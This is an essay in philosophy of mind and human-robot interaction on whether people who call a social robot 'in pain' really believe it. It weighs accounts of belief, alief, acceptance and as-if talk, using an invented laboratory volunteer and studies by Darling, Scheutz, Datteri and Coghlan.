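# Do people who say a machine feels pain believe it?

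## What people say, do and believe about robots in pain

Social robots are machines with bodies that engage people through movement, sound and facial expression. Companies sell them as toys, pets and companions, and some react to rough handling as an animal might. Pleo, a toy dinosaur that went on sale in 2007, twists and turns when someone holds it upside down. People often treat such machines gently, and many describe them as frightened, sad or hurt. Psychologists, roboticists and philosophers disagree about what this behaviour shows about people's beliefs, and agreeing on whether the robots feel anything would not settle the dispute. Some conclude that people believe, at least for a moment, that the machine feels something. Others think people talk about a hurt robot much as they talk about a hurt puppet.

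An invented case shows why it is hard to tell whether people who say a robot is in pain believe it. Ruth, a volunteer in a laboratory study, plays with a kitten-sized robot for ten minutes. The experimenter then hands her a mallet and asks her to hit it. She taps it lightly, and the robot squeals and draws in its legs. Ruth lifts the mallet again, holds it in the air for several seconds, says "it's hurting" and puts the mallet down. An hour later, the experimenter asks her whether the robot felt anything, and she says, "Of course not."

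A camera can record what Ruth did and the two things she said, but not what she believed while the mallet was in the air. We have to infer that, and people hold back from hitting things for many reasons. The toy may be expensive, the squeal may be unpleasant, or somebody may be watching. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a reason of the last kind in *Could You Kill A Robot*, a Hidden Brain podcast interview in front of a live audience. She had said that her own Pleo was not alive, but she declined to hit the one on stage with a hammer. She knew from her research that less empathic people strike a robot toy sooner, so hitting it "would say something about me as a person".

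Ruth's words are as hard to interpret as her pause. When she says "It's hurting," she may be saying what she thinks is going on inside the toy, or she may be describing what the toy is doing, as a filmgoer might say that the hero is scared. Her denial over tea doesn't settle what she believed either. She may have been embarrassed, and she may have thought differently an hour earlier.

Real people combine these things as Ruth does. Darling and a friend, Hannes Gassert, once ran a workshop at a conference in Geneva where groups named five Pleos and played with them for about an hour. The organisers then told the groups to torture and kill the robots, and they refused. One woman tried to strike another group's dinosaur to save her own group's, but ended up petting it. Drawing on Darling's later account, Amanda Sharkey (2024) reports in *Could a robot feel pain?* that the participants, when asked,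 agreed that the robot was "just an unfeeling machine" but still felt uncomfortable about mistreating it. Darling calls the setting nonscientific. The workshop shows that the same person can refuse to hurt a robot and deny that it feels anything, but it doesn't show why.

### Pain and the detection of damage

Pain is a phenomenal state, meaning that it feels like something to the one who has it. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling the experience associated with such damage. The association revised this definition in 2020. *Nociception versus Pain*, from the University of California, San Francisco, explains that the new version no longer relies on a person's ability to describe the experience, which allows for pain in a creature that cannot report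 it.

Nociception is the detection of actual or threatened damage, together with the body's reaction to it. It can happen as a reflex, without any feeling. Sharkey gives cases in which either nociception or pain occurs without the other. Soldiers wounded in battle may at first be unaware of any pain, even though their tissue is badly damaged, and people who have lost a limb can still feel pain in it. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) gives the non-biological example of a household thermostat, which detects a fall in temperature and turns on the furnace, though nobody supposes that it suffers from the cold.

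Engineers have given some robots considerable ability to detect and react to impacts. Sharkey describes a system by Kuehn and Haddadin that turns a collision into "pain" signals of varying strength and, at the strongest, pulls a robot arm away from whatever struck it. Feng and Zeng trained a small humanoid robot to link the sight of a black object with the blow that followed, so that it moved away when the object next appeared. Other machines show signs of pain but use very simple mechanisms to produce them. Simroid, a practice patient for dental students, yelps and grimaces when a student pokes it too hard. Ruth's toy is similar, with a sensor that registers the tap and a program that plays the squeal.

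Researchers who run studies like Ruth's mostly take for granted that their robots feel nothing, because the machines have no nervous system or living body that maintains itself, and they cry out only because a designer made them do so. Sharkey contrasts this with the work on fish. Braithwaite and Sneddon injected trout with bee venom or vinegar, saw them behave as if in distress, and found that morphine stopped the behaviour. No one has comparable evidence for a toy dinosaur. The philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot deserves moral status if it behaves roughly as a being with moral status does across similar circumstances, whatever is going on inside it. A single squeal from Ruth's robot would be weak evidence that it meets this standard.

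This assumption matters little to the question about Ruth. If the robot did feel the tap, a belief that it was in pain would be true instead of false, but we still wouldn't know whether Ruth held it.

### The belief claim

Researchers often write that people "attribute" or "ascribe" pain to robots. Mental state attribution means crediting a thing with a mental state, whether or not the person doing so believes it has one. The belief claim is that people commonly believe some machines literally have feelings, as a dog does. This could be true even if nobody believes it of a factory arm. The claim covers only people who can see that they are dealing with a machine, so it excludes a caller who mistakes a synthetic voice for a human receptionist.

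Supporters of the claim have different kinds of belief in mind. The plainest is conscious belief, which a person holds knowingly and would admit to. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, are at least partly concerned with this kind. They write of an "illusion" that a robot is sentient, emotional and caring, and they worry most about young children and about older people with cognitive limitations. They allow that people who know something about robotics may enjoy a robot as they would a magic show, knowing that there is a trick. Their most vivid evidence is that some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and will give up their own bed so that it can sleep. It is hard to deny that someone who acts like this believes the doll is a baby. But that person is mistaken about what the object is, whereas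 Ruth knows that she has a robot in front of her.

A belief might also be conscious and very brief. Among the supporters, Matthias Scheutz, who studies how people interact with robots, makes the argument that best fits this version. He bases it on a story that Darling (2012) also tells in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*. The United States military was testing a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time and continuing on the rest. The colonel in charge could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself forward and called off the test as inhumane. Scheutz wrote in 2012 that there was only one explanation: the colonel had projected agency onto the robot and ascribed to it some inner life, possibly even feelings. That seems too quick, because someone can find a sight hard to watch without thinking that anything in it is in pain.

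In an earlier paper, *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, Scheutz and Crowell argue that such a belief could arise because people read signs of inner states in faces, postures and voices quickly and automatically, and do the same with machines. They do not say how long the belief lasts, though a belief that a cue sets off automatically could well fade when the cue stops. In their experiments, 35 people had three minutes to guide a robot, using spoken commands, to a place from which it could transmit data. After the first minute the robot said that its battery was low and that they had to hurry. For some participants its voice also began to sound stressed, and these people afterwards agreed more strongly than before that robots should have goals of their own and some autonomy. Scheutz and Crowell say that the voice created the impression of a robot that was "stressed" and "afraid", and they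 call displays that instil such beliefs "to some extent deceptive". Yet none of the five questions that participants answered both before and after the task was about whether this robot had felt stress. The researchers inferred that belief as the most likely link between the tone of voice and the answers.

Darling thinks people may unconsciously believe that robots have feelings. She says explicitly that most people know robots are not alive, but she is interested in how little that knowledge affects them. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO told researchers that they put it out of the room while they changed clothes, or felt guilty when they returned it to its box, though they were fully aware that it was a robot. She writes that even for informed adults, the difference between alive and lifelike may be "muddled enough in our ..." to justify treating robotic companions as we treat pets. She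 told Hidden Brain that people automatically and subconsciously associate a robot's way of moving with states of mind. Association is much weaker than belief, since the smell of disinfectant can bring illness to mind without persuading anyone that they are ill. In a 2021 book, however, Darling goes further and says that people who reject the idea intellectually may still assume, without noticing, that some robots have a far richer inner life than the machines possess. An honest denial like Ruth's is no evidence against an unconscious belief, which makes this version of the claim easy to defend but the hardest to check.

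### Four readings of one participant

Ruth's pause, her remark and her denial are compatible with each of the following.

- She believed that the robot was in pain. The belief may have lasted for three seconds or for half an hour, and by the time the tea arrived she had dropped it.
- She believed it without knowing that she did. Had the experimenter asked her while the mallet was in the air, she would have said no, sincerely, and would have been wrong about herself.
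- She spoke and acted as if the robot were in pain and never believed that it was. This is the as-if reading, which several philosophers have put forward against the belief claim.
- She was unsure.

Uncertainty gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because a yes-or-no question at the end of a session doesn't let participants express it. A person in doubt can have a good reason to stop. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has proposed, as one principle for such cases, that people multiply their confidence that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, and treat the product as its actual moral value. Suppose Ruth thinks there is one chance in fifty that the thing on the table can suffer. She then has a small reason to spare it, which is enough because she loses nothing by putting down the mallet. Sebo is describing how people ought to act, and few participants can be doing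 this calculation. Still, someone could refuse to hit a robot, for the robot's sake, while thinking it very probably feels nothing. Ruth's "of course" counts against this reading in her case, unless an hour away from the squealing had made her more confident that the robot felt nothing.

The same interpretation may not apply to everyone. Darling reports that small children are regularly confused when asked whether a robot feels pain. Unlike an engineer who flinches when the robot squeals, these children may be unsure whether it does.

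### Deception and the treatment of machines

Whether social robots deceive people depends largely on which reading is right. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception need not be intended, just as nobody intended the peppered moth's colouring to hide it from birds. In their view, a person who believes that a robot has emotions and cares about her has been deceived, whatever the manufacturer meant. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom they are answering, count it as deception only if someone intentionally creates a false belief that the robot is a real human or animal. Both accounts require a false belief, so if Ruth was only speaking as if the robot felt pain, its squeal did not deceive her on either account. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes deception about the outside world, "superficial state deception", in which a robot's signals suggest an inner state that it lacks, and the concealment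 of a state or capacity that it has. A display of pain falls under superficial state deception, which Danaher doubts is best thought of as deception at all.

The remedy also depends on how we interpret what people say. Under a British research council's principles of robotics, designers should make it clear to vulnerable users that a robot is a machine. That could help a child who consciously believes that her toy is in pain. It would do little for an adult who unconsciously believes this, because she already knows that the robot is a machine, or for an adult who is only speaking as if the robot were in pain, because she has no false belief to correct.

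Other dangers do not depend on people believing that a robot has feelings. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses the owner's attachment to it to sell her things. Her attachment is enough for this to work, and people grow attached to many objects that they do not think have feelings.

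The answer also affects what lawmakers can conclude from polls and experiments. Darling argues that societies may come to protect robots because people care about them, whatever the robots are like inside, and she thinks animal law already works this way. Americans have banned the slaughter of horses for meat but eat cows, though no biological difference justifies this, and early campaigns to save the whales drew little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. On Darling's argument, Ruth's reluctance matters politically whether or not Ruth believed the robot felt pain. But a survey in which many respondents tick "robots can feel pain" may not prove that the public regards machines as possible victims. If most of those respondents were talking as if robots felt pain, without believing it, the survey has measured how people describe robots, or how much they dislike watching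 a beating. That might support a rule against staging such beatings in front of children, but it would not show that voters want the law to protect robots for their own sake.

Even sincere belief may change behaviour less than one would expect. Sharkey notes that British law has recognised lobsters as sentient since 2022 but still allows people to boil them alive.

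## What it takes to believe that a machine feels pain

Whether Ruth believed that the robot was in pain depends partly on what a belief is. Philosophers agree on a starting point, which is that to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). A person can do this without reflecting. Ruth believes that she has a head even when her mind is on something else, so she could have believed that the robot was in pain without ever considering the matter. Philosophers disagree about what taking something to be the case involves, and their disagreement matters most for people like Ruth, whose actions don't match their answers.

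### Belief as a stored representation

Most philosophers of mind think of a belief as a representation that a person stores in the mind and can retrieve when it is relevant. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, gives the example of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. When she wants a drink, she retrieves that information and walks to the kitchen. She also retrieves it when a guest asks whether there is any beer.

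A mental representation counts as a belief only if the person draws conclusions from it and combines it with what she wants when she decides what to do. Storing it isn't enough, since the early visual system contains representations that nobody would call beliefs. Suppose the squeal put "this robot is in pain" into Ruth's mind, and she put down the mallet because she doesn't want to cause pain. A dislike of squealing would explain her action equally well, so we have to look at what else she concluded. People who believe that a dog is in pain also conclude that somebody should look at its leg, that it may go on hurting after it falls quiet, and that whoever hit it did something wrong. If Ruth drew no such conclusions about the robot, and wouldn't have drawn them with more time, there is little reason to say that she had stored a belief about its pain.

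Some representationalists require much less for belief. Eric Mandelbaum holds that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even after rejecting it as obviously false, because the mind has stored the content and it has begun to influence the person's thinking. The person also believes that dogs are not made of paper. By this standard, Ruth very probably believed that the robot was in pain, since she heard herself say so. But anyone who has read the sentence "the robot is in pain" would believe it too, and Darling and Scheutz surely mean something stronger by belief when they explain why people spare robots.

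Mandelbaum's example depends on the idea that one mind can store two contradictory representations. Ruth might have retrieved "it's in pain" beside the robot and "it feels nothing" over tea. Borgoni (2014), in *Dissonance and Irrationality*, defends this kind of description for some people whose automatic behaviour contradicts what they sincerely assert. Borgoni argues that such people are in conflict with themselves, and that a milder description leaves the conflict out. This is a good argument when somebody is visibly torn, but Ruth showed no sign of being torn when she said "of course not".

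### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle described belief in terms of a person's tendencies, without mentioning anything stored. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is having a broad set of tendencies like these. Schwitzgebel, who defends a version of the view, includes tendencies to feel and think as well as act. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge would feel surprised to find none, whether or not she showed it.

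A missing tendency doesn't always count against the belief. A skater who says nothing about the ice because he would enjoy watching the others fall in still believes that it is thin. But such excuses must have some limit. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that there are in-between cases, where someone fits the pattern too well for us to deny that they have the belief, but not well enough for us to say that they do. He invents Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, and her bias affects her grading. He also invents Kaipeng, a convinced Stoic who judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Schwitzgebel would not say yes or no if asked whether Juliet believes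 in racial equality. He would instead describe what she does in each setting, as one might say that a computer is stable except after a print job.

Ruth shows some of the pattern that goes with believing a robot is in pain. She stopped, said it was hurting, and may have felt a pang. But if she never asked what became of the robot, and didn't mind when the next volunteer picked up the mallet, then most of the pattern is missing, and "she didn't believe it" describes her better than "in between". Juliet's bias turns up in her classroom, on hiring committees and in conversations with cashiers, while the only evidence that Ruth believed it is one pause and one remark. An AIBO owner who both hid from the robot dog while undressing and felt guilty about putting it in a box would be a better candidate for "in between".

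Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, instead explains people like Kaipeng by saying that their confidence changes sharply with their circumstances. Kaipeng is sure in his study that death isn't bad, and much less sure under fire. Ruth's confidence that the robot was in pain could likewise have jumped at the squeal and gone by the time the tea arrived. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't tell us what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn. The objection is weaker in Ruth's case because "this robot is in pain" concerns something that was over in seconds, whereas Juliet's belief concerns a standing fact, so she ought to have some view of it even when nothing brings it up.

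His other objection, that shifting confidence can't explain two opposed responses at once, does apply to Ruth. Juliet can undervalue a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion, and Ruth may have been thinking "it's only a toy" while she held the mallet in the air. Shifting confidence also doesn't explain her denial. The experimenter asked whether the robot *had* felt anything, so if Ruth had earlier been confident that it had, she must have changed her mind about the same event. But during that hour she learned nothing new about the robot except that it had gone quiet.

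Schwitzgebel thinks in-between cases of belief favour his account over representationalism, on which a mind has either stored a representation or it hasn't. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that he mischaracterises representationalism, which can explain these cases too. Schwitzgebel had already granted part of this in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, where he says that a representation can play some of the roles typical of belief and not others, and that the contrary impression comes mostly from the metaphors of boxes and files.

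### Alief

Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, often feel frightened as they step out. They believe the glass will hold, or they would stay off it. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) calls the state that frightens them an "alief". A typical alief is a mental state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts triggers it automatically. On the Skywalk, the alief combines the sight of a sheer drop, fear and an urge to retreat. Ruth's alief might combine the impression of a squealing creature, distress and an urge to stop hitting.

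Gendler takes several of her examples from the psychologist Paul Rozin. His participants ate a piece of fudge and then balked at another piece of the same fudge in the shape of dog faeces. They also watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, put a "sodium cyanide" label on one themselves, and were then reluctant to eat from it. People were still reluctant in a follow-up study where the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Gendler concludes that an alief doesn't involve regarding anything as true, even in imagination, since the word "cyanide" puts people off despite the "not". If Ruth's pause came from an alief, telling her beforehand that the robot could not feel might have made little difference.

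Gendler judges what people in such cases believe by what they would say if asked, where they would bet, what they would infer from their other beliefs, and how they behave overall. She rules out doubt because nobody in these examples acts as though they had a narrow escape. Someone who throws a dart at a friend's photograph doesn't sigh with relief that the friend is unhurt. By these criteria, Ruth probably believed all along that the robot felt nothing. If she had asked anxiously afterwards whether it was all right, we would have to take doubt more seriously.

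Alief explains Ruth's pause more easily than her remark. Gendler's filmgoer, Charles, shrieks and clutches his chair when green slime oozes towards the camera, but he doesn't tell his neighbour that the slime is about to kill them. Ruth's "It's hurting" describes the robot, and a readiness to move isn't enough to make someone say such a thing. She may have blurted it out, as people say "careful!" to a falling vase. If she didn't, her words need a separate explanation, such as the as-if reading.

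Gendler ties belief to the part of our thinking that responds to evidence, and alief to habit and association. Schwitzgebel thinks these are mixed together in any real mind. Habits respond to evidence too, since a man who starts parking in a new place soon turns the right way out of his office without thinking about it, and considered opinions can be quite insensitive to evidence. Ruth's denial may be one of those opinions. Adults know they are supposed to say that toys don't feel, and she may never have examined the question.

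Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Ruth believed that another blow would bring another squeal, and she didn't want to hear it. That is enough to explain why she put the mallet down, but not why a participant would keep hesitating with the sound off. *Alief or belief?* suggests deciding case by case, since a person with a phobia of heights may need a different description from someone who merely hesitates on the glass. Similarly, a volunteer who refuses to touch the mallet may differ from Ruth, who had already used it once.

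### Belief and acceptance

People can also decide to treat a statement as true. L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance and distinguished it from belief in 1989. Gilbert and Pilchman quote the definitions from his later book in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. To believe that p is to be disposed, when thinking about the matter, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". To accept that p is to have "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". Someone who accepts a statement uses it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true. In Cohen's view, acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, while belief is involuntary and comes in degrees.

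Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one setting and not in another, and he distinguishes this from supposition and pretence. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, proposes that when people seem to have a moral reason to believe something their evidence doesn't support, what they have is a reason to accept it. For example, a parent who doesn't want her children to practise cruelty might adopt a policy of treating a robot pet as something that can be hurt. She would reason from that premise ("don't drop him, that hurts") and could still consistently say that the toy feels nothing.

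If Ruth had adopted such a policy for the session, her later denial did not retract anything she had said. But a person has to decide on a policy, and Ruth seems to have been caught by surprise, so she may not have had time to adopt one.

Cohen's definition of belief raises a different possibility. When Ruth heard the squeal, it may simply have felt true to her that the robot was in pain. One such moment would not be a belief, because Cohen requires that a claim *normally* feel true to someone who considers it, and this one didn't when Ruth considered it over tea. Critics have also doubted whether feeling is the right test. Leslie Stevenson points out that someone can feel that their spouse is in the house while knowing that the spouse is dead, and we would not say that this person believes the spouse is at home. Ruth may likewise have felt that the robot was in pain without believing it.

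### When to posit an unconscious belief

Darling suggests that people unconsciously assume robots have a richer inner life. This requires that people can believe something they sincerely deny, which several philosophers allow. Schwitzgebel argues that if believing something involves living accordingly, people can be wrong about what they believe. He mentions a husband who sincerely denies that his wife is having an affair but sometimes acts as if he knows, and would call the husband's belief in-between. David Hunter goes further and holds that a person can fully believe something she judges to be false, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and disown the wish.

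The risk in appealing to unconscious belief is that it can explain any behaviour after the fact. One way to limit this risk is to start from what beliefs ordinarily do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal connections that many philosophers treat as typical: perception produces beliefs, inference produces beliefs, beliefs combine with desires to produce intentions, and beliefs lead to sincere assertions. An unconscious belief lacks the last connection, so the evidence for it has to come from the other three.

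The connection with desire is especially useful because the same belief should produce different behaviour in people who want different things. If the husband checks his wife's phone when he wants reassurance and avoids a certain restaurant when he wants a quiet evening, only a suspicion about the affair explains both. Someone who unconsciously believed that a robot was in pain should do more than avoid hitting it. She might handle the leg that had been hit more carefully than the others, even when the robot was silent, or choose a padded box for it over a hard one. She should also reason from the belief without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, and an unconscious belief would show in conclusions that made no sense without it.

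Ruth's pause meets none of these conditions. An alief or a dislike of the noise explains it just as well and assumes less. She may still have had an unconscious belief, but the pause is no reason to think she did.

### The intentional stance

Much of the research on how people think about robots borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics, as when we work out a diver's path through the air. From the design stance, we assume a thing will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and ask what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

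Successfully predicting what a machine will do by attributing wants to it doesn't show whether a person believes those wants are real. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, illustrate this with a chess computer. A novice playing against it can't calculate what its circuits will do and doesn't know its program, so she thinks "it wants my queen" and defends the queen. Her defence is the same whether or not the computer really wants anything. Someone certain that it had a mind could attribute the same wants to it, and make the same move, as someone certain that it had none.

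Dennett also holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a pattern that the intentional stance captures well, so a good enough chess machine would have beliefs. But that is a view about the machine, and the novice can use the stance without having heard of his theory.

Pain fits the intentional stance less well than wanting does. To predict that the robot will pull its leg away, Ruth only has to treat it as wanting to avoid the mallet. Theriault and Young remark that a player who got bored with her chess computer could turn it into a toaster without qualms. To explain moral concern, they draw on Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack's proposal that people attribute feelings from a separate "phenomenological stance". So even if Ruth had been using the intentional stance, that alone would not explain why she spared the robot.

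### Datteri's argument

Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who research human-robot interaction, distinguish between which mental states people ascribe to robots and whether people think robots have minds. They hold that someone can explain a robot's behaviour by its mental states without taking a position on whether those states are real, as people do with cartoon characters. In 2025 Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher at the University of Milano-Bicocca, argued that it is unclear how anyone could explain a robot's behaviour this way without taking such a position.

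Datteri proposes that attributing a state to a robot consists in believing that the robot is in that state. He reaches this proposal by rejecting accounts based on behaviour. Attribution can't consist in uttering a certain sentence, because people can attribute states in silence and don't stop when they stop talking. He rejects any other particular piece of behaviour for a similar reason. He also thinks that saying a person treats the robot as if it were in the state only means that an onlooker would best explain her behaviour by supposing that she believes it is.

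1. A person attributes a state to a robot if and only if she believes that the robot is in that state.
2. Committing oneself to the reality of a robot's state also consists in believing that the robot is in it.
3. So nobody can attribute a state to a robot without being committed to its reality.

Someone might reply that people believe these things only figuratively. Datteri answers that a sentence can be figurative, but he can't see what it would be to believe something figuratively.

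The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether to accept the first one. Datteri offers it as a plausible analysis that others may replace, and he leaves at least one alternative unexplored, which is that attribution might consist in a readiness to say certain things if asked. He sets this aside because it is hard to say what such a readiness is, but dispositionalists think belief itself consists of such tendencies. If they are right, attributions could be in-between too.

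Many researchers use "attribute" in other senses. Some count a participant as attributing pain if she says that the robot is in pain or ticks a box to that effect. She can easily do this without believing it, and Datteri agrees that words are unreliable evidence of belief. Others mean that the participant uses a mental state to predict what the robot will do, like the novice at chess. Datteri would call the same thing acceptance, and it doesn't require belief either. Thellman and Ziemke can keep their distinction in both senses.

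Datteri's argument does count against anyone who changes the meaning of "attribute" halfway. A researcher who has shown that people tick a box attributing pain to a robot can't go on to say that they believe the robot feels pain. Datteri complains that studies infer attributions too directly from what people say and tick. His definition makes every attribution a belief, but in practice this makes attributions much harder to find, so it helps the belief claim less than it might seem to.

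He also sorts the positions people may take on whether a robot's mental states are real. He calls these positions folk-ontological stances, and researchers based a pilot survey on them in 2026. His own examples are mostly about a small humanoid robot that "believes that this is an apple". If we apply the stances to pain, each of the following people could say "it's hurting".

- Realism: a volunteer believes that the robot is in pain, just as a dog would be.
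- Eliminativism: a volunteer believes that the robot is not in pain, and says that it is because she wants the experimenter to stop.
- Reductionism: an engineer believes that the robot feels nothing but that its impact sensor has passed a threshold, which makes "it's hurting" a better description than "it's hungry".
- Fictionalism: a father playing vets with his daughter believes that the robot is in pain in the story they have made up.
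- Agnosticism: a visitor has no belief either way about whether the robot is in pain, and repeats what everyone else in the room is saying.
- Instrumentalism: a technician assumes that the robot is in pain whenever its leg is bent, because this helps her predict when it will pull away.

Datteri separates instrumentalism from the other stances because it is a form of acceptance. The technician has decided how to reason, and she can combine that decision with any belief about the robot, including realism. Some of the other stances can also be combined. The father is probably an eliminativist as well, since he can believe that the robot is in pain in the story but not in reality.

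Agnosticism in this sense requires having no belief on the matter at all, which Datteri considers improbable even for people watching animated triangles. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that the robot suffers is not agnostic, because she has an opinion about how likely it is. The taxonomy has no obvious place for her, and Ruth might be such a person.

### Where the accounts differ

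The table lists what we should expect from someone in Ruth's place under each account. The rows for stored and dispositional belief describe a person who holds the belief consciously and fully.

| Account | Speech at the time | Action | Later denial | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored representation | "It's hurting" reports what she believes | Spares the robot because she doesn't want to cause pain | Unlikely, unless she changed her mind or also stored the opposite | Concludes that it needs help and that hitting it was wrong |
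| Full pattern of dispositions | Says the same whenever the subject comes up | Treats the robot gently in many settings | Unlikely, and she would be surprised to learn that it felt nothing | Draws these conclusions readily |
| In-between belief | Varies with the setting | Gentle in some settings and careless in others | Sincere, but only part of the picture | Draws some of the conclusions |
| Alief against a contrary belief | An exclamation that she would withdraw if asked | Pauses or flinches, even if she knows that it can't feel | Sincere, with no change of mind | Draws none of them |
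| Acceptance without belief | Speaks from a premise she has adopted | Spares the robot while the purpose lasts | Sincere, and takes nothing back | Draws them, but only for that purpose |
| Unconscious belief | May let it slip, but denies it if asked | Protects the robot in varied ways and gives other reasons | Sincere but mistaken | Draws them without noticing why |

Where the cells differ, the dispute is at least partly about facts. For example, an experimenter could find out whether Ruth would have gone on to wonder if the leg needed attention. The denial column is the least informative, because four of the six accounts predict a sincere denial.

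Other disagreements would remain even if we knew everything Ruth would do, think and feel. Gendler and Schwitzgebel could agree on every detail of Juliet's conduct, and Gendler would still say she believes in racial equality while Schwitzgebel would say this isn't quite right. Schwitzgebel thinks there are only better and worse ways of using the concept of belief, given the facts and what we value. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* he recommends counting how people live as part of what they believe, because that is what we ought to care about most. Gendler makes the opposite choice because she thinks belief should be something that changes with the evidence.

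Researchers who disagree about whether someone believes a machine feels pain may disagree about the facts or only about the word "belief". Suppose an AIBO owner knows that the dog is a machine but feels guilty about shutting it in its box. One researcher may call her guilt part of a belief that the dog minds, and another may call it an alief, an automatic response to appearances. If both expect the same behaviour from her, they disagree only about the word. They disagree about a fact if they expect different reactions from her when she learns that the dog's sensors have been dead for a week. The news should relieve her if she feels guilty because she believes that the dog minds the box. If her guilt comes from an alief, she could feel just as guilty, because the dog looks the same as before.

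## The argument that talk of robot pain is meant only "as if"

There is more than one way to say "the robot is in pain" without claiming that it really is. Defenders of the as-if reading don't all have the same one in mind, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. For each way, the list below gives a test sentence in which it is the obvious reading.

- Metaphor: "My laptop is in pain, I've got sixty tabs open." The speaker compares the laptop with a suffering person in order to say that it is overloaded.
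- Scare quotes: "The robot is 'in pain', as the brochure puts it." Scare quotes are quotation marks, written or implied, by which a speaker holds back from a word's usual commitment.
- Make-believe: "He's in pain, so you be the vet and I'll hold his paw." The speaker is making a move in a game.
- Describing a depiction: "The one on the left is in pain and the one on the right is asleep." The speaker is reporting what two robots in a shop window portray, as a museum guide might describe a painted saint.
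- A technical sense: "The arm is in pain above level three, and then it pulls back." An engineer has borrowed the word as a label for a state of the machine.
- Voicing a feeling: "Oh no, it's in pain, I can't watch!" The sentence does much the same job as "Poor thing!"

Unlike metaphors and technical senses, make-believe doesn't change what "pain" means. When a girl playing vets says her patient hurts, she uses the word in its ordinary sense without asserting that the patient hurts. Somebody can likewise use "pain" literally of a robot without believing that the robot is in pain.

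Ruth's "It's hurting" doesn't sound like a metaphor or an engineer's label, and nobody had invited her to play a game. She was more likely describing what the toy portrayed, voicing her own distress, or both.

### Coghlan's case

In 2024 the philosopher Simon Coghlan argued in detail against the claim that people who say a robot feels pain believe it, even briefly or unconsciously. He begins by noting that people who supposedly hold this belief may deny that they ever did. Such denials can be wrong, but he thinks they mean that anyone who attributes the belief to people must argue for it, and he finds the usual arguments weak.

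Some writers say that people willingly suspend their disbelief and so talk themselves into an illusion. Coghlan imagines a child who says that her blank-faced doll, Charlie, is upset about missing the playground, and cuddles the doll. The child is using her imagination, and it would be a stretch to say that the doll has fooled her. People need no such effort when a robot cries and writhes as somebody beats it, because they see at once what it is expressing. Coghlan allows that the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may be suspending disbelief when saying that it is sad about its flat battery.

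More often, supporters of the belief claim say that people infer feelings in a machine from its likeness to a human being, or project feelings onto it. Many add that a very slight likeness is enough. Coghlan tests this idea against a 1944 short film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which a circle and some triangles move around and interact. Most viewers described the shapes as angry, jealous, afraid or excited.

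1. The process that leads people to call a robot afraid is the same one that leads them to call a moving triangle afraid.
2. In the case of the triangle, it doesn't make them believe that anything feels fear.
3. So the fact that this process is at work gives us no reason to think that people believe a robot feels fear.

A supporter could deny the second step and say that viewers did believe, for a moment, that the triangle was afraid. Coghlan finds this highly implausible, and Heider and Simmel never claimed it. The better reply is to accept the argument but deny that it settles much. One process can give people an impression of fear in both cases, and whether they believe it may depend on what else they know or notice. The same visual process makes a straight stick look bent in water and shows us sticks that really are bent, but we believe our eyes only in the second case. A squealing robot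 with a face gives Ruth more cues than a triangle would. So the film shows that using mental words, even spontaneously, is not enough to establish belief, but it leaves open whether robots sometimes produce belief as well as the impression.

Darling and others argue that people project human feelings onto robots just as they do onto their dogs. Coghlan doubts that people ordinarily project feelings onto dogs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Rob Sparrow, who points out that we didn't learn what loyalty was from humans and then extend the idea to dogs, since dogs that wait for a dead owner are among our clearest examples of it. Coghlan thinks our concepts of pain and fear also grew out of living with both people and animals. If so, we aren't projecting human feelings onto a dog when we see that it is in pain, and the comparison with dogs can't support the claim that we project feelings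 onto robots.

This weakens one argument for the belief claim, but it may strengthen another. If people see that a yelping dog is in pain without inferring or projecting anything, a good enough imitation of one might set off the same recognition, and they would form a false belief just as directly. Coghlan notes that supporters of the belief claim can drop the comparison with animals and keep the idea of projection for machines. They could instead drop projection and keep the comparison.

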